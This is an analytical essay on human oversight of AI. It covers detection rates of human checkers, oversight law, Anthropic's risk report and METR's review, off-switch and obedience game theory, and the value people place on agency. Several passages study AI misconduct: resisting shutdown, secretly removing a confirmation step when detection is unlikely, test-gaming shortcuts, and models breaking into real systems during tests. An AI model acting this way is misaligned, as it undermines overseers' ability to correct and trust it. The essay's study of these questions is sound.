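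Suppose a worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and can't spot any of the AI's errors. With values close to those in the model's illustration, the worker gains 8 points from a success, loses 6 from a failure, and loses 2 to the effort of doing the task by hand. Working by hand is therefore worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2 = 2.5 points on average. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time, handing over the task is worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points, so the worker keeps doing it by hand.

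Now suppose the AI's success rate rises to 65%. Handing over the task is then worth 3.1 points, so the worker stops doing it by hand. The AI's improvement therefore lowers the overall success rate from 75% to 65%. The employer, who gains 14 points from a success and loses 12 from a failure, is worse off until the AI succeeds about 73% of the time.

A worker who is good at checking can achieve a higher success rate with the AI than either would alone. If the AI succeeds on 65% of tasks, and the worker finds it worth the effort to catch 71% of its errors and redoes those tasks with their usual success rate, about 84% of tasks succeed. In this model, AI makes the ability to check more valuable than the ability to do the work quickly. Employers can encourage checking by rewarding it where they can observe it, which Huang and colleagues find widens the range of workers who check.

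They also try the model on one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays, counting a reading as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone was right 44.7% of the time, the AI alone 36.8%, and the clinician with AI 39.5%. Using the AI cut the clinician's reading time by about a third. If the clinician started from the AI's answer and then checked it, these figures imply a detection rate of only 9%. But the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single X-ray, so the 9% illustrates how to estimate a detection rate but is weak evidence about clinicians. A more general weakness is that the model takes the worker's stakes as given. Professional pride or fear of a lawsuit could make a doctor check much more than a worker paid by the task.

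### Oversight that the law requires

Governments often respond to doubts about an algorithm by requiring a person to approve its decisions. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimizing systems without making them safe.

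A benefits office that buys an unreliable fraud-detection program would have to defend the program itself if no person were involved in the decisions. If a clerk signs every decision, the office can promise that a person is in charge, and the clerk takes the blame when the program wrongly cuts off someone's payments. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review both before the agency went ahead.

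Green's argument shows that having a checker is poor evidence of how many errors are caught, but not that human checks are useless. In the database example, a check that caught only 10% of errors would still be worthwhile. An organisation can measure the detection rate by planting known errors among the real cases, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' luggage. If the planted errors get through, the organisation should stop citing the check as a reason to trust the system.

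The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law of this kind. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. A stop button works only if the AI doesn't resist it, a problem researchers have studied with a formal model called the off-switch game. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

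These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 addresses part of Green's criticism, since it requires effective oversight and names automation bias, one of the main reasons oversight fails. But it sets no minimum detection rate, and telling people about automation bias may not protect them from it, as the trial with trained physicians suggests. In-Mind describes a further risk, which is that people who are legally responsible for a decision may override good answers because they want to contribute something and simply approving the AI's answer feels wrong to them. This raises the rate of false stops without raising the rate of detection. It matters less in the database example than it would in a clinic,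 because a check that catches half of the harmful commands would still be worthwhile if the programmer blocked up to 45% of the good ones.

### Checks that don't depend on watching every action

Defenders of oversight can reply that checking is often much easier than doing. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude is 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to check reliably by eye. A program checks every step, so people only need to confirm that the proof establishes the theorem they wanted and relies on no extra assumptions. However good an AI is at finding proofs, it can't get a false one accepted unless the checking program has a flaw.

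Few tasks have a standard that exact, but a task without one may still have an easy test that catches some of the mistakes. The company could run each command on a copy of its database and count the remaining records. This kind of test can detect close to 100% of the damage it measures, but it will miss a command that changes the prices without deleting any records. For a diagnosis or a long-term business plan, the only conclusive test may be to wait and see what happens.

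AI can also help people check work, and there is some evidence of this from scientific reviewing. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of people who used AI reviews in a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The survey found that 53.9% considered the reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

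Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding different kinds of reviewers. In the study with 45 scientists, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. If a person and an AI each catch half of all errors independently, they catch 75% together. If they catch the same half, the second check adds nothing, and still expecting 75% is called correlation neglect. So the best argument for keeping a person may be that people miss different errors than the AI does, even if they miss more.

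Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes both the value and the limits of using AI to check AI. During security tests, Claude models broke into outsiders' real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and they did have access. Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 records of such tests and found three incidents. The search missed a group of records that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January.

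Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious as the four it already knew about. Reading those 9.2 million records at one a minute would take a person about 77 working years, so people could not have done this review without AI. But the first search failed because it didn't cover the right records, and people noticed only when they went through the material for another purpose. Claude's review of Claude is also weaker evidence for anyone who doubts premise 3, because an aim the models share could affect both the work and the review.

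People can also oversee the rules an AI works under instead of watching each action. For example, Buterin proposes that agents should never hold the private key to someone's cryptocurrency, and an AI can be given a database account that can't delete records. Regulators can also set a standard in advance. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes of an AI that screens for eye disease without a specialist rereading the images. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, meeting targets the researchers had agreed on beforehand for the US drug and device regulator. The regulator could judge whether the overall error rate was acceptable without a clinician having to catch each mistake.

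A standard set before release can go out of date, so someone also has to check samples afterwards. Sánchez gives the example of a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it independently, it ranked a patient with sepsis as higher risk than one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians treating one patient at a time could not easily have noticed the fault, because it was visible only across many patients.

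Checking a random sample of commands takes little of a reviewer's time, but it finds harm after it has happened. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and a reviewer recognises half of the harmful ones they read, reading 6,000 randomly chosen commands gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the sample comes from a month in which the agent issued 100,000 commands, the agent would already have run about 100 harmful ones. This is acceptable if the company can undo the damage. If nobody can undo an action, the company needs a rule that blocks it or a person who approves each instance. That person can give each request much more attention if the agent requests approval only for those actions.

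### Can developers vouch for an AI's aims?

People could relax these checks if developers could show that their models pursue the right aims. Anthropic publishes one of the most detailed attempts to show this. Its August 2026 risk report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims the company did not intend) as low. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

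Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies more on the models' good behaviour than on anyone's ability to stop them. It rates severe, widespread and undiscovered misalignment in a model as "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that Anthropic's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, had raised the same doubt about Anthropic's alignment tests.

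In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then examined the argument for the low rating. Their best guess is that Anthropic is right about the level of risk, but they call its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

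The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed parts of the review, though METR says the company removed nothing and no conclusions changed. An outside review this critical, published under those terms, is good evidence that developers can't yet vouch for their models' aims with much confidence.

How confident people need to be depends on how much harm the AI could do. If the worst loss in the database example were $1 billion, having a programmer who catches half of the harmful commands would be worth $70 per command unless the chance of harm was below about one in 7 million. Neither Anthropic's rating nor METR's best guess comes close to showing that the chance is that low, so a check with a decent detection rate is still worth its cost for actions with very large and irreversible consequences.

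Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the low rating mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. This is a problem for the argument for stepping aside. As AI systems become more capable, Premise 1 becomes more plausible, but these reviewers lose their main reason for thinking that a model with the wrong aims would do little harm.

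## Would a capable AI gain anything by deferring to people?

An AI defers when it lets a person decide even though it could act by itself. Whether a capable AI would leave its stop button alone depends partly on what it gains or loses by deferring. In formal models of this choice, the AI always picks the action that best serves its goal. The models with the most hopeful results also assume that the AI wants what people want but isn't sure what that is.

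### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot that is considering some action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims only to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how good the action is because people can't write down everything they care about.

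Suppose an AI assistant has found a non-refundable holiday for its user. It thinks there is an 80% chance the user will love it, which would be worth +10 to them, and a 20% chance they will hate it, which would be worth −20. Booking at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and dropping the idea is worth 0. If the user never makes a mistake, asking first is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because they will approve a holiday they would love and refuse one they would hate.

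Asking is worth more because this user's veto, unlike a random interruption, carries information. If a power cut stopped one booking in five regardless of what the user thought of the holiday, waiting to see whether the power failed would be worth only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes this general. It assumes that the person is rational, meaning that they let the action go ahead exactly when it is good for them. Asking is then never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The gain over the robot's next best option is

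*gain from asking* = the smaller of (chance of good × average benefit) and (chance of bad × average loss)

For the holiday, these amounts are 8 and 4, so the gain is 4. The theorem holds however confident the robot is, as long as it isn't certain. It is related to the standard result in decision theory that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

### Confidence and human error

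Real people make mistakes. If the user answers wrongly with probability *e*, whether the holiday is good or bad, asking is worth 8 − 12*e*, which beats booking at once as long as *e* is below one third. But if the assistant has read years of the user's messages and is 99% sure they will love the holiday, booking at once is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. In that case, asking is better only if the user errs less than about 2% of the time.

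| Assistant's confidence | Value of booking at once | Value of asking a user who never errs | Asking wins if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

An assistant therefore has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. If its confidence is justified, this is good for the user, whose own mistakes would do more harm than the assistant's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

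When more is at stake, an assistant can be more confident and still gain by deferring. If a bad holiday were worth −1,000 instead of −20, an assistant that was 99% sure would lose 0.1 on average by booking at once. Asking would then be its best option even if the user were wrong almost half the time.

Assuming a fixed error rate also underrates people a little, because they tend to make fewer mistakes when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the chance that the person allows an action at 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where *U* is the action's value to them and β measures how erratic they are. With β = 5, the user has a 12% chance of refusing a holiday they would love and a 2% chance of approving one they would hate. Asking is then worth about 7.0 to the assistant that is 80% sure, which should still ask, and about 8.7 to the one that is 99% sure, which should book.

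Designers could make an AI defer more by making it less confident than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. Suppose the user errs 10% of the time. An assistant that should be 99% sure but is only 80% sure will ask, and lose the user about 0.8 points compared with booking at once. The opposite error is worse in this example, because an assistant that is 99% sure but should be only 80% sure will book, and lose the user 2.8 points compared with asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. They want designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

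### Should the AI follow orders?

The person in the off-switch game can only approve or refuse. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) lets the person give a series of orders. The robot learns from them what the person values, and can follow or ignore each one. The robot's "autonomy advantage" is how much better off the person is, on average, when the robot acts on its own estimate of what is best than when it follows the orders. This resembles premise 1, that the AI does the task better than a person would, except that the AI here already shares the person's aim.

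Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with an accurate model of the person never does worse on average than one that obeys every order. It does better unless the person always gives the best order. Over time, the robot comes to follow an order only when it is the best option. It eventually gains more by disobeying an erratic person than a careful one, but it learns more slowly from an erratic person because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

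This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a user keeps ordering train tickets because they worry about emissions, but the assistant's model of their preferences includes only price and travel time. The assistant may decide that the orders are mistakes and book flights. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, where people cared about ten features of each action, a robot whose model lacked some of them could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient at first, but it still gained the full advantage in the end.

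Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its model may be incomplete. If the model includes everything the person cares about, some set of preferences will nearly always explain a single order. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if it had seen no others. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, so it continues to obey. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

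Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience. This is sensible advice for the holiday assistant, since nobody can list in advance everything a user might care about. For the same reason, premise 1 only partly supports stepping aside. An AI can be much better than a person at finding flights and still be wrong to overrule a request for a train.

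### When each side knows something different

A person who knows less than the AI may be a poor judge of its plans even if they reason perfectly. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a user who wants an AI to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI knows whether the deletion program it has is a legacy or a modern one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

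| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks without saying which program it has, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. The average result is then 1. If the AI instead runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones, the user knows that any program it asks about is modern, and still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average result rises to 1.75. The AI therefore has a reason not to defer, even though it shares the user's aim and the user makes no reasoning errors.

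In this example, the AI could solve the problem by telling the user which program it has. The user could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is one of its best policies. If the person can pass on everything instead, the AI never needs to defer. This fits Amin and colleagues' finding that a person adds nothing once the AI has all of that person's cues.

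Giving a person more information, but not all of it, can make the AI defer less. In a version of the example with three operating systems, when the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask, but when the user can see the whole number, it should run one type of program without asking. The user's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33 even though the AI defers less often. How often an AI defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves someone, provided that the payoffs include everything the person cares about. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs may leave some of those things out.

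### When asking has a cost

Both versions of the off-switch game attach no penalty to asking, but in practice asking takes up people's time. When the holiday assistant is 99% sure, asking gains the user at most 0.2 points, so it shouldn't ask if the interruption would be worse for them than losing that much. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a longer task in which asking and overseeing both carry a penalty. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act by itself or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust the AI or oversee it. The person can change what happens only if the AI asks and they have chosen to oversee.

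Overman and Bayati prove that if the AI gains by acting instead of asking at some step, the person doesn't lose by it, provided two conditions hold. The first is that whenever either side changes its behaviour, its payoff changes by exactly as much as a measure that both sides share. The second, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that the person gets no separate benefit from the AI asking more often. Both conditions hold if the AI and the person have identical rewards, but the guarantee is then true by definition.

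The researchers also tested whether systems can learn when to ask. They turned 144 scenarios into step-by-step tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one to play the AI and the other to play the human overseer. In tasks the models hadn't trained on, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, while the overseer checked at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. This is good evidence that a system can learn to save its questions for risky steps. It provides little evidence about human overseers, because no people took part and the researchers had set up the tasks so that asking and overseeing together always made a risky step safe.

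*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private knowledge for both the AI and the person. In its main example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf when its sensors show that a bracket is giving way. Going ahead would be worth −840 to the operator on average, compared with +430 if the bracket were sound. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of danger. They therefore value the plan at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load will probably fall.

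The operator would stop the robot if they knew that it asked only when it had found a danger. The robot doesn't know whether this operator cares more about safety or speed. But even if it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they would want it to stop, asking would lose 100 and prevent an average loss of 420.

Tong suggests designing systems so that their questions are credible, for example by making them rare. By that standard, Claude Code's permission prompts, which users nearly always approved, were probably too common to work as warnings. The warehouse failure also depends on the robot having no way to refuse the task or say that the bracket is broken. Either ability would prevent the accident without a special rule about questions.

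### When the AI has learned all it can

Yudkowsky objects that an AI's uncertainty about what people want won't keep it deferential for long, a problem he calls "fully updated deference". People might argue that the AI should let them switch it off because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But the AI could instead learn about the goal by studying people, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.

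Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about its goal only from the person's decision to use the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Suppose the holiday assistant could learn from the user's old messages exactly which holidays they would love. It would average 8 without asking, compared with 6.8 if it asked a user who errs 10% of the time. If the user might switch it off before it finished reading, it would have a reason to disable the switch first.

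If the assistant learns exactly what the user wants, the user loses little when it stops asking. The danger is that it may become certain of something false. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humans' favourite colour. The AI is trying to serve human preferences and isn't quite sure what the colour is, but that is the wrong question, and people who answered it would still get a universe full of paperclips.

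More data won't necessarily correct an error in how the AI interprets data. If the holiday assistant's model leaves out emissions, another hundred train bookings may only make it more confident that the user likes slow journeys or often makes mistakes. It can explain the user's complaints in the same way. Milli and colleagues' check for missing features partly addresses this by treating puzzling orders as a sign that the model is incomplete. But designers have to build in the check while the AI is still uncertain enough about what people want to let them correct it.

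### When the AI's goal is different

These models assume that the AI is trying to serve people, which is a version of premise 3. Overman and Bayati show how their guarantee weakens when this is only roughly true. Suppose the AI's and the person's rewards each differ from a shared reward by at most κ at every step. The AI may then gain by acting without asking while the person loses up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, the possible loss is 400κ, so a small difference in aims can lead to a large loss over a long task.

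If the AI's goals are completely different from the user's, the off-switch theorem gives it no reason to defer. Suppose the holiday assistant's goal is to make as many bookings as possible, and each one is worth 10 to it whether or not the user enjoys the trip. Booking at once is worth 10, but asking a user who never errs is worth only 8 on average, because they refuse one holiday in five. The assistant might still ask for information it needs to make the booking, such as a passport number, but it would gain nothing by letting the user refuse.

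People who can stop an AI are therefore an obstacle to it if its goal differs from theirs. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that avoiding shutdown would be a useful step towards almost any goal. Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The AI only needs to recognise that it will achieve less if someone switches it off, changes its goal or takes away its tools. This doesn't require a survival instinct or any dislike of people.

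An AI with a different goal may still defer if resistance is too risky. Suppose the assistant could gain 2 points by secretly removing the confirmation step before its next booking. If the user caught it, they would stop using it, and it would lose 100 points from future bookings. With a 10% chance of getting caught, its average loss would be 10 points, more than the 2 it would gain, so it would leave the step alone. If it became skilful enough to cut that chance to 1%, the average loss would fall to 1 point and it would remove the step. Until then, it would behave just like an assistant that shared the user's aims. So it matters that METR's reviewers relied mainly on the models' limited abilities when they accepted Anthropic's low risk rating.

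The argument that an AI will resist interference depends on several assumptions. The AI has to compare a wide range of actions by how well they serve its goal, including unusual ones such as disabling its own off switch. The goal must still be unfinished when people step in. The AI must also lose less by resisting than by giving way.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions all of these assumptions, though her main target is the stronger claim that AI systems will try to take over the world. She argues that a system can reliably work towards a goal without looking for every possible way to achieve it. For example, a robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of simple rules about how to move in each room, none of which would lead it to think about its off switch. Buyers might prefer such systems, as employers often prefer staff who follow rules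 to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

Grace also argues that many AI systems may have only short-term goals. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend it gathering resources to get better at chess. Even for long-term goals, a takeover may take far too much effort to be worth trying. Grace would like some good romance, for example, and controlling the universe might help, but it is clearly not the best way to find it.

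Short-term goals and the effort required are much stronger reasons to doubt that an AI would attempt a takeover than to doubt that it would resist interference. The chess player still has a reason to stop someone from clearing the board before the game ends, and an AI may need only a few seconds to remove a confirmation step.

The point about rule-following systems holds up better, because a system that never considers its off switch won't disable it. But this was easier to rely on in 2022, before developers began selling agents that pursue an objective through many steps. Some of these agents find routes that nobody intended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, passed programming tests by returning the expected values, which was a shortcut to what its training had rewarded. This is very different from resisting shutdown, but it is evidence that an agent can do more than follow the obvious route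 to its goal.

Grace adds that the same reasoning would seem to make corporations an existential threat. They pursue goals, seek power and can do far more than any individual, yet people have mostly kept them under control. This is a good reason not to treat the argument as a proof. But people can restrain corporations partly because the people who work in them can refuse to take part or report what they know. Replacing those workers with AI agents would remove some of that protection.

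### Deference that doesn't depend on a gain

An AI could also defer without gaining anything by it. The models calculate what an ideal decision-maker would do, but real systems do what their training has led them to do. Developers can reward a system for accepting correction, which might work even if its goals differ from people's. However, the system may not keep deferring in situations unlike those in training.

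Other researchers have tried to build deference into the goal itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by Nate Soares and others to adjust an agent's goal so that it would let people switch it off. At best, this made the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Overman and Bayati cite a 2025 proposal by Nayebi that ranks an agent's aims in strict order and doesn't depend on the agent being unsure what people want. If accepting correction ranked above the task, no gain on the task could outweigh it. But a proof about such an agent, or about the robot in the off-switch game, doesn't show how to train one.

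In the models, the AI also serves only one person, whose preferences don't change. If the assistant is booking for a family, one parent's veto is weak evidence of what the children would enjoy. A system that serves millions of people would need a way to decide whose veto counts.

Finally, the off-switch game gives the holiday the same value whether the user approved it or the assistant booked it without asking. The ask-burden assumption also rules out any separate benefit to the person from being asked more often. But some people would like to choose their own holiday, even if they sometimes choose badly. If being asked were worth 1 point to the user, the assistant that was 99% sure should ask as long as the user erred less than about 12% of the time, up from 2%. Even an assistant certain that the user would love the holiday should ask, unless the user was fairly likely to refuse it by mistake.

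## Is human agency worth a worse result?

Someone who chooses their own holiday may enjoy it less than the one an AI would have booked. If they do, and only the result matters (premise 4), they would have been better off letting the AI book. People who reject this premise value human agency, the capacity to make and carry out the decisions that shape one's life. They make three claims about agency, which conflict with premise 4 to different degrees.

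The most modest claim is that agency is useful. Doctors who keep reading scans, for example, stay able to notice when the AI misreads one. This claim is compatible with premise 4, because it justifies a worse result now only by better results later. If practice cases maintained the same skill, the doctors could leave the real scans to the AI.

A stronger claim is that making one's own choices is part of a good life, so a better holiday that someone didn't choose could leave them worse off. If so, premise 4 is false, although a large enough improvement in the holiday might still make up for the loss of choice.

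The strongest claim for human agency is that people have a right to decide certain matters even if they decide badly, so a better result doesn't justify overruling them. A patient may refuse an operation that would probably save their life, and the surgeon may not operate, even if sure that the patient is wrong.

### Mill's automatons

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases, and even put up churches and say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the people of his own day for these machines, though he called those people "starved specimens" of what nature could produce.

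Mill's example of the automatons is less relevant to delegation than it looks. The automatons replace the people themselves, so he is arguing that people are worth more than the work they do. When a machine builds a family's house, the family is still there, perhaps with more time for other things.

Just before this passage, Mill argues against letting others choose for us. He compares judgement and moral preference to muscles, which strengthen only with use. Mill says someone who lets the world choose their plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate. He grants that such a person might be guided onto a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asks what their "comparative worth as a human being" would be. His argument rests on a psychological claim, that unused faculties weaken, and an ethical one, that developed faculties are valuable apart from what they produce.

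The psychological claim is plausible, but it isn't an argument against every act of delegation. Mill writes that people use these faculties in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves. They would therefore lose a great deal of practice by handing over decisions about their career, friendships and politics, but little by handing over a tax return.

Mill's reasons for not simply following custom also apply to AI advice. The experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misread it. A custom may also suit most people but not a particular person. Even a good and suitable custom doesn't develop the abilities of someone who follows it only because it is the custom. An AI with more data and a better knowledge of its user can answer the earlier objections, but the last one remains however good its advice becomes. An explanation can help, because someone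 who weighs the reasons for advice before following it is still using their own judgement.

Mill also wanted people to try different ways of living so that others could see which ones worked. If millions of people follow the same AI's advice, they may all do well by present knowledge but discover less. This is another argument that agency is useful, and it applies even to people who would rather not choose for themselves.

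John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to act on their opinions only "so long as it is at their own risk and peril", a condition he called indispensable.

### Nozick's machines

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a machine that can give people any experience they want. Someone using it would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things as well as feel as if we are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make.

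Much of this doesn't apply to a world run by AI, because that world would be real. Its houses would keep out the rain, its medicines would cure people, and nobody would have to be deceived. The experience machine also takes over a whole life, while people can hand tasks to an AI one at a time. In 1989, Nozick allowed that a short stay in the machine might be harmless or even useful.

The wish to do things still applies, though. Nozick goes on to imagine a "result machine", which produces in the world any result that its user would have produced. The novel now exists and has readers, but its supposed author did not write it. This machine is much closer to an AI agent, except that a good enough agent would write a better novel than its user could. Nozick is most disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us. He suggests that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact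 with reality.

He offers this only as a possibility, and supports it mainly with the reluctance he expects readers to feel. That reluctance varies with the activity. A parent who left a child's upbringing to a machine would miss most of what they wanted from having a child, but hardly anyone feels they are missing part of their life when a machine washes their clothes. Nozick's example therefore gives us good reason to keep some activities for ourselves, but little reason to insist on using every tool ourselves.

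### What people give up to stay in control

Everyday behaviour rarely shows whether people value control for its own sake, because a manager who refuses to delegate may just expect to do a better job. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment designed to separate the two motives.

Participants played in pairs, as a principal and an agent. The principal began with the right to make the decisions about a project. Both players chose between two versions of the project, and they could prefer different ones. They also chose a level of effort, which set the project's chance of success. They made these choices before they knew whose would count, and the player whose choices counted paid for the effort. The principal also set a minimum effort for the agent. If the agent had chosen at least that much, the agent's decisions took effect, and otherwise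 the principal's did.

At the minimum she named, the principal should be indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. Each option amounts to a lottery, with a known chance of known payoffs. In the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues presented the same lotteries to the principals without mentioning the game, and measured how much guaranteed money each lottery was worth to them. For someone who cares only about payoffs, the two lotteries should be worth the same. Any difference is the price of control:

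*value of control = value of the delegation lottery − value of the control lottery*

On average, the delegation lotteries were worth 16.7% more. A typical principal would keep a decision worth $100 to her until handing it over was worth about $117. Because she valued both lotteries herself, her attitude to risk and her guesses about the agent can't explain the gap. Most participants put a positive value on control, and that value rose with the stakes. It was also higher when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's, the opposite of what we would expect if people kept control because they distrusted the agent's aims.

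The result seems robust. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) repeated the experiment in *A replication and an extension to team decision making* and closely matched the original findings for individuals. Overall, teams valued control about as much as individuals did. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes experiments in France and Japan that tested three possible motives: independence from others, power and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. This makes the preference more likely to extend to AI, because wanting to rely on oneself doesn't require another person to command or escape from. But the agents in the original experiment were people, so 16.7% may be the wrong figure for an AI.

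In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. An AI advisor suggested moves in one game, an AI coach commented on players' own ideas in another, and an AI delegate could play for them in the third. Players chose each turn whether to use the help. Although 44% of players liked the advisor best and only 19% preferred the delegate, groups made significantly larger total gains only when they had access to the delegate. With the advisor or the coach, players often changed or ignored proposals that would have created more value than their own.

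When some players in this experiment used the delegate, its offers raised the gains of those who weren't using it by 21.6%, so keeping control can leave other people with smaller gains. The experiment can't show how much the players valued control itself, because some of them may have thought their own offers were better.

People also want control over some things much more than others. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered tasks from nine areas of life, and participants were more willing to hand over travel and communication than health care or professional work. Those who worried that automating a task would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation, even after the researchers controlled for trust in the AI. Many would let an AI do most of a task if they kept the final say. The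 situations were imagined, and people may choose differently when a real agent could save them time.

Wanting control doesn't prove that it is good for us, but the experiments are still a problem for premise 4 in its simplest form. An employer or designer who counts only the payoff leaves out something that most people will pay for, though only up to a point. A participant who gives up control for an extra 20% treats it as one good among others. This is much better support for the claim that agency is part of a good life than for a right to decide regardless of the outcome.

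### If nobody needed our work

The law lecturer John Danaher opens his 2019 book *Automation and Utopia* by stating that human obsolescence is imminent. In Futures Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, he explains that he means people's activities will become less significant, not that people will die out. He welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks work is bad for most people most of the time. He worries more about automation in the rest of life, where it can distract and manipulate people and leave them with less to achieve.

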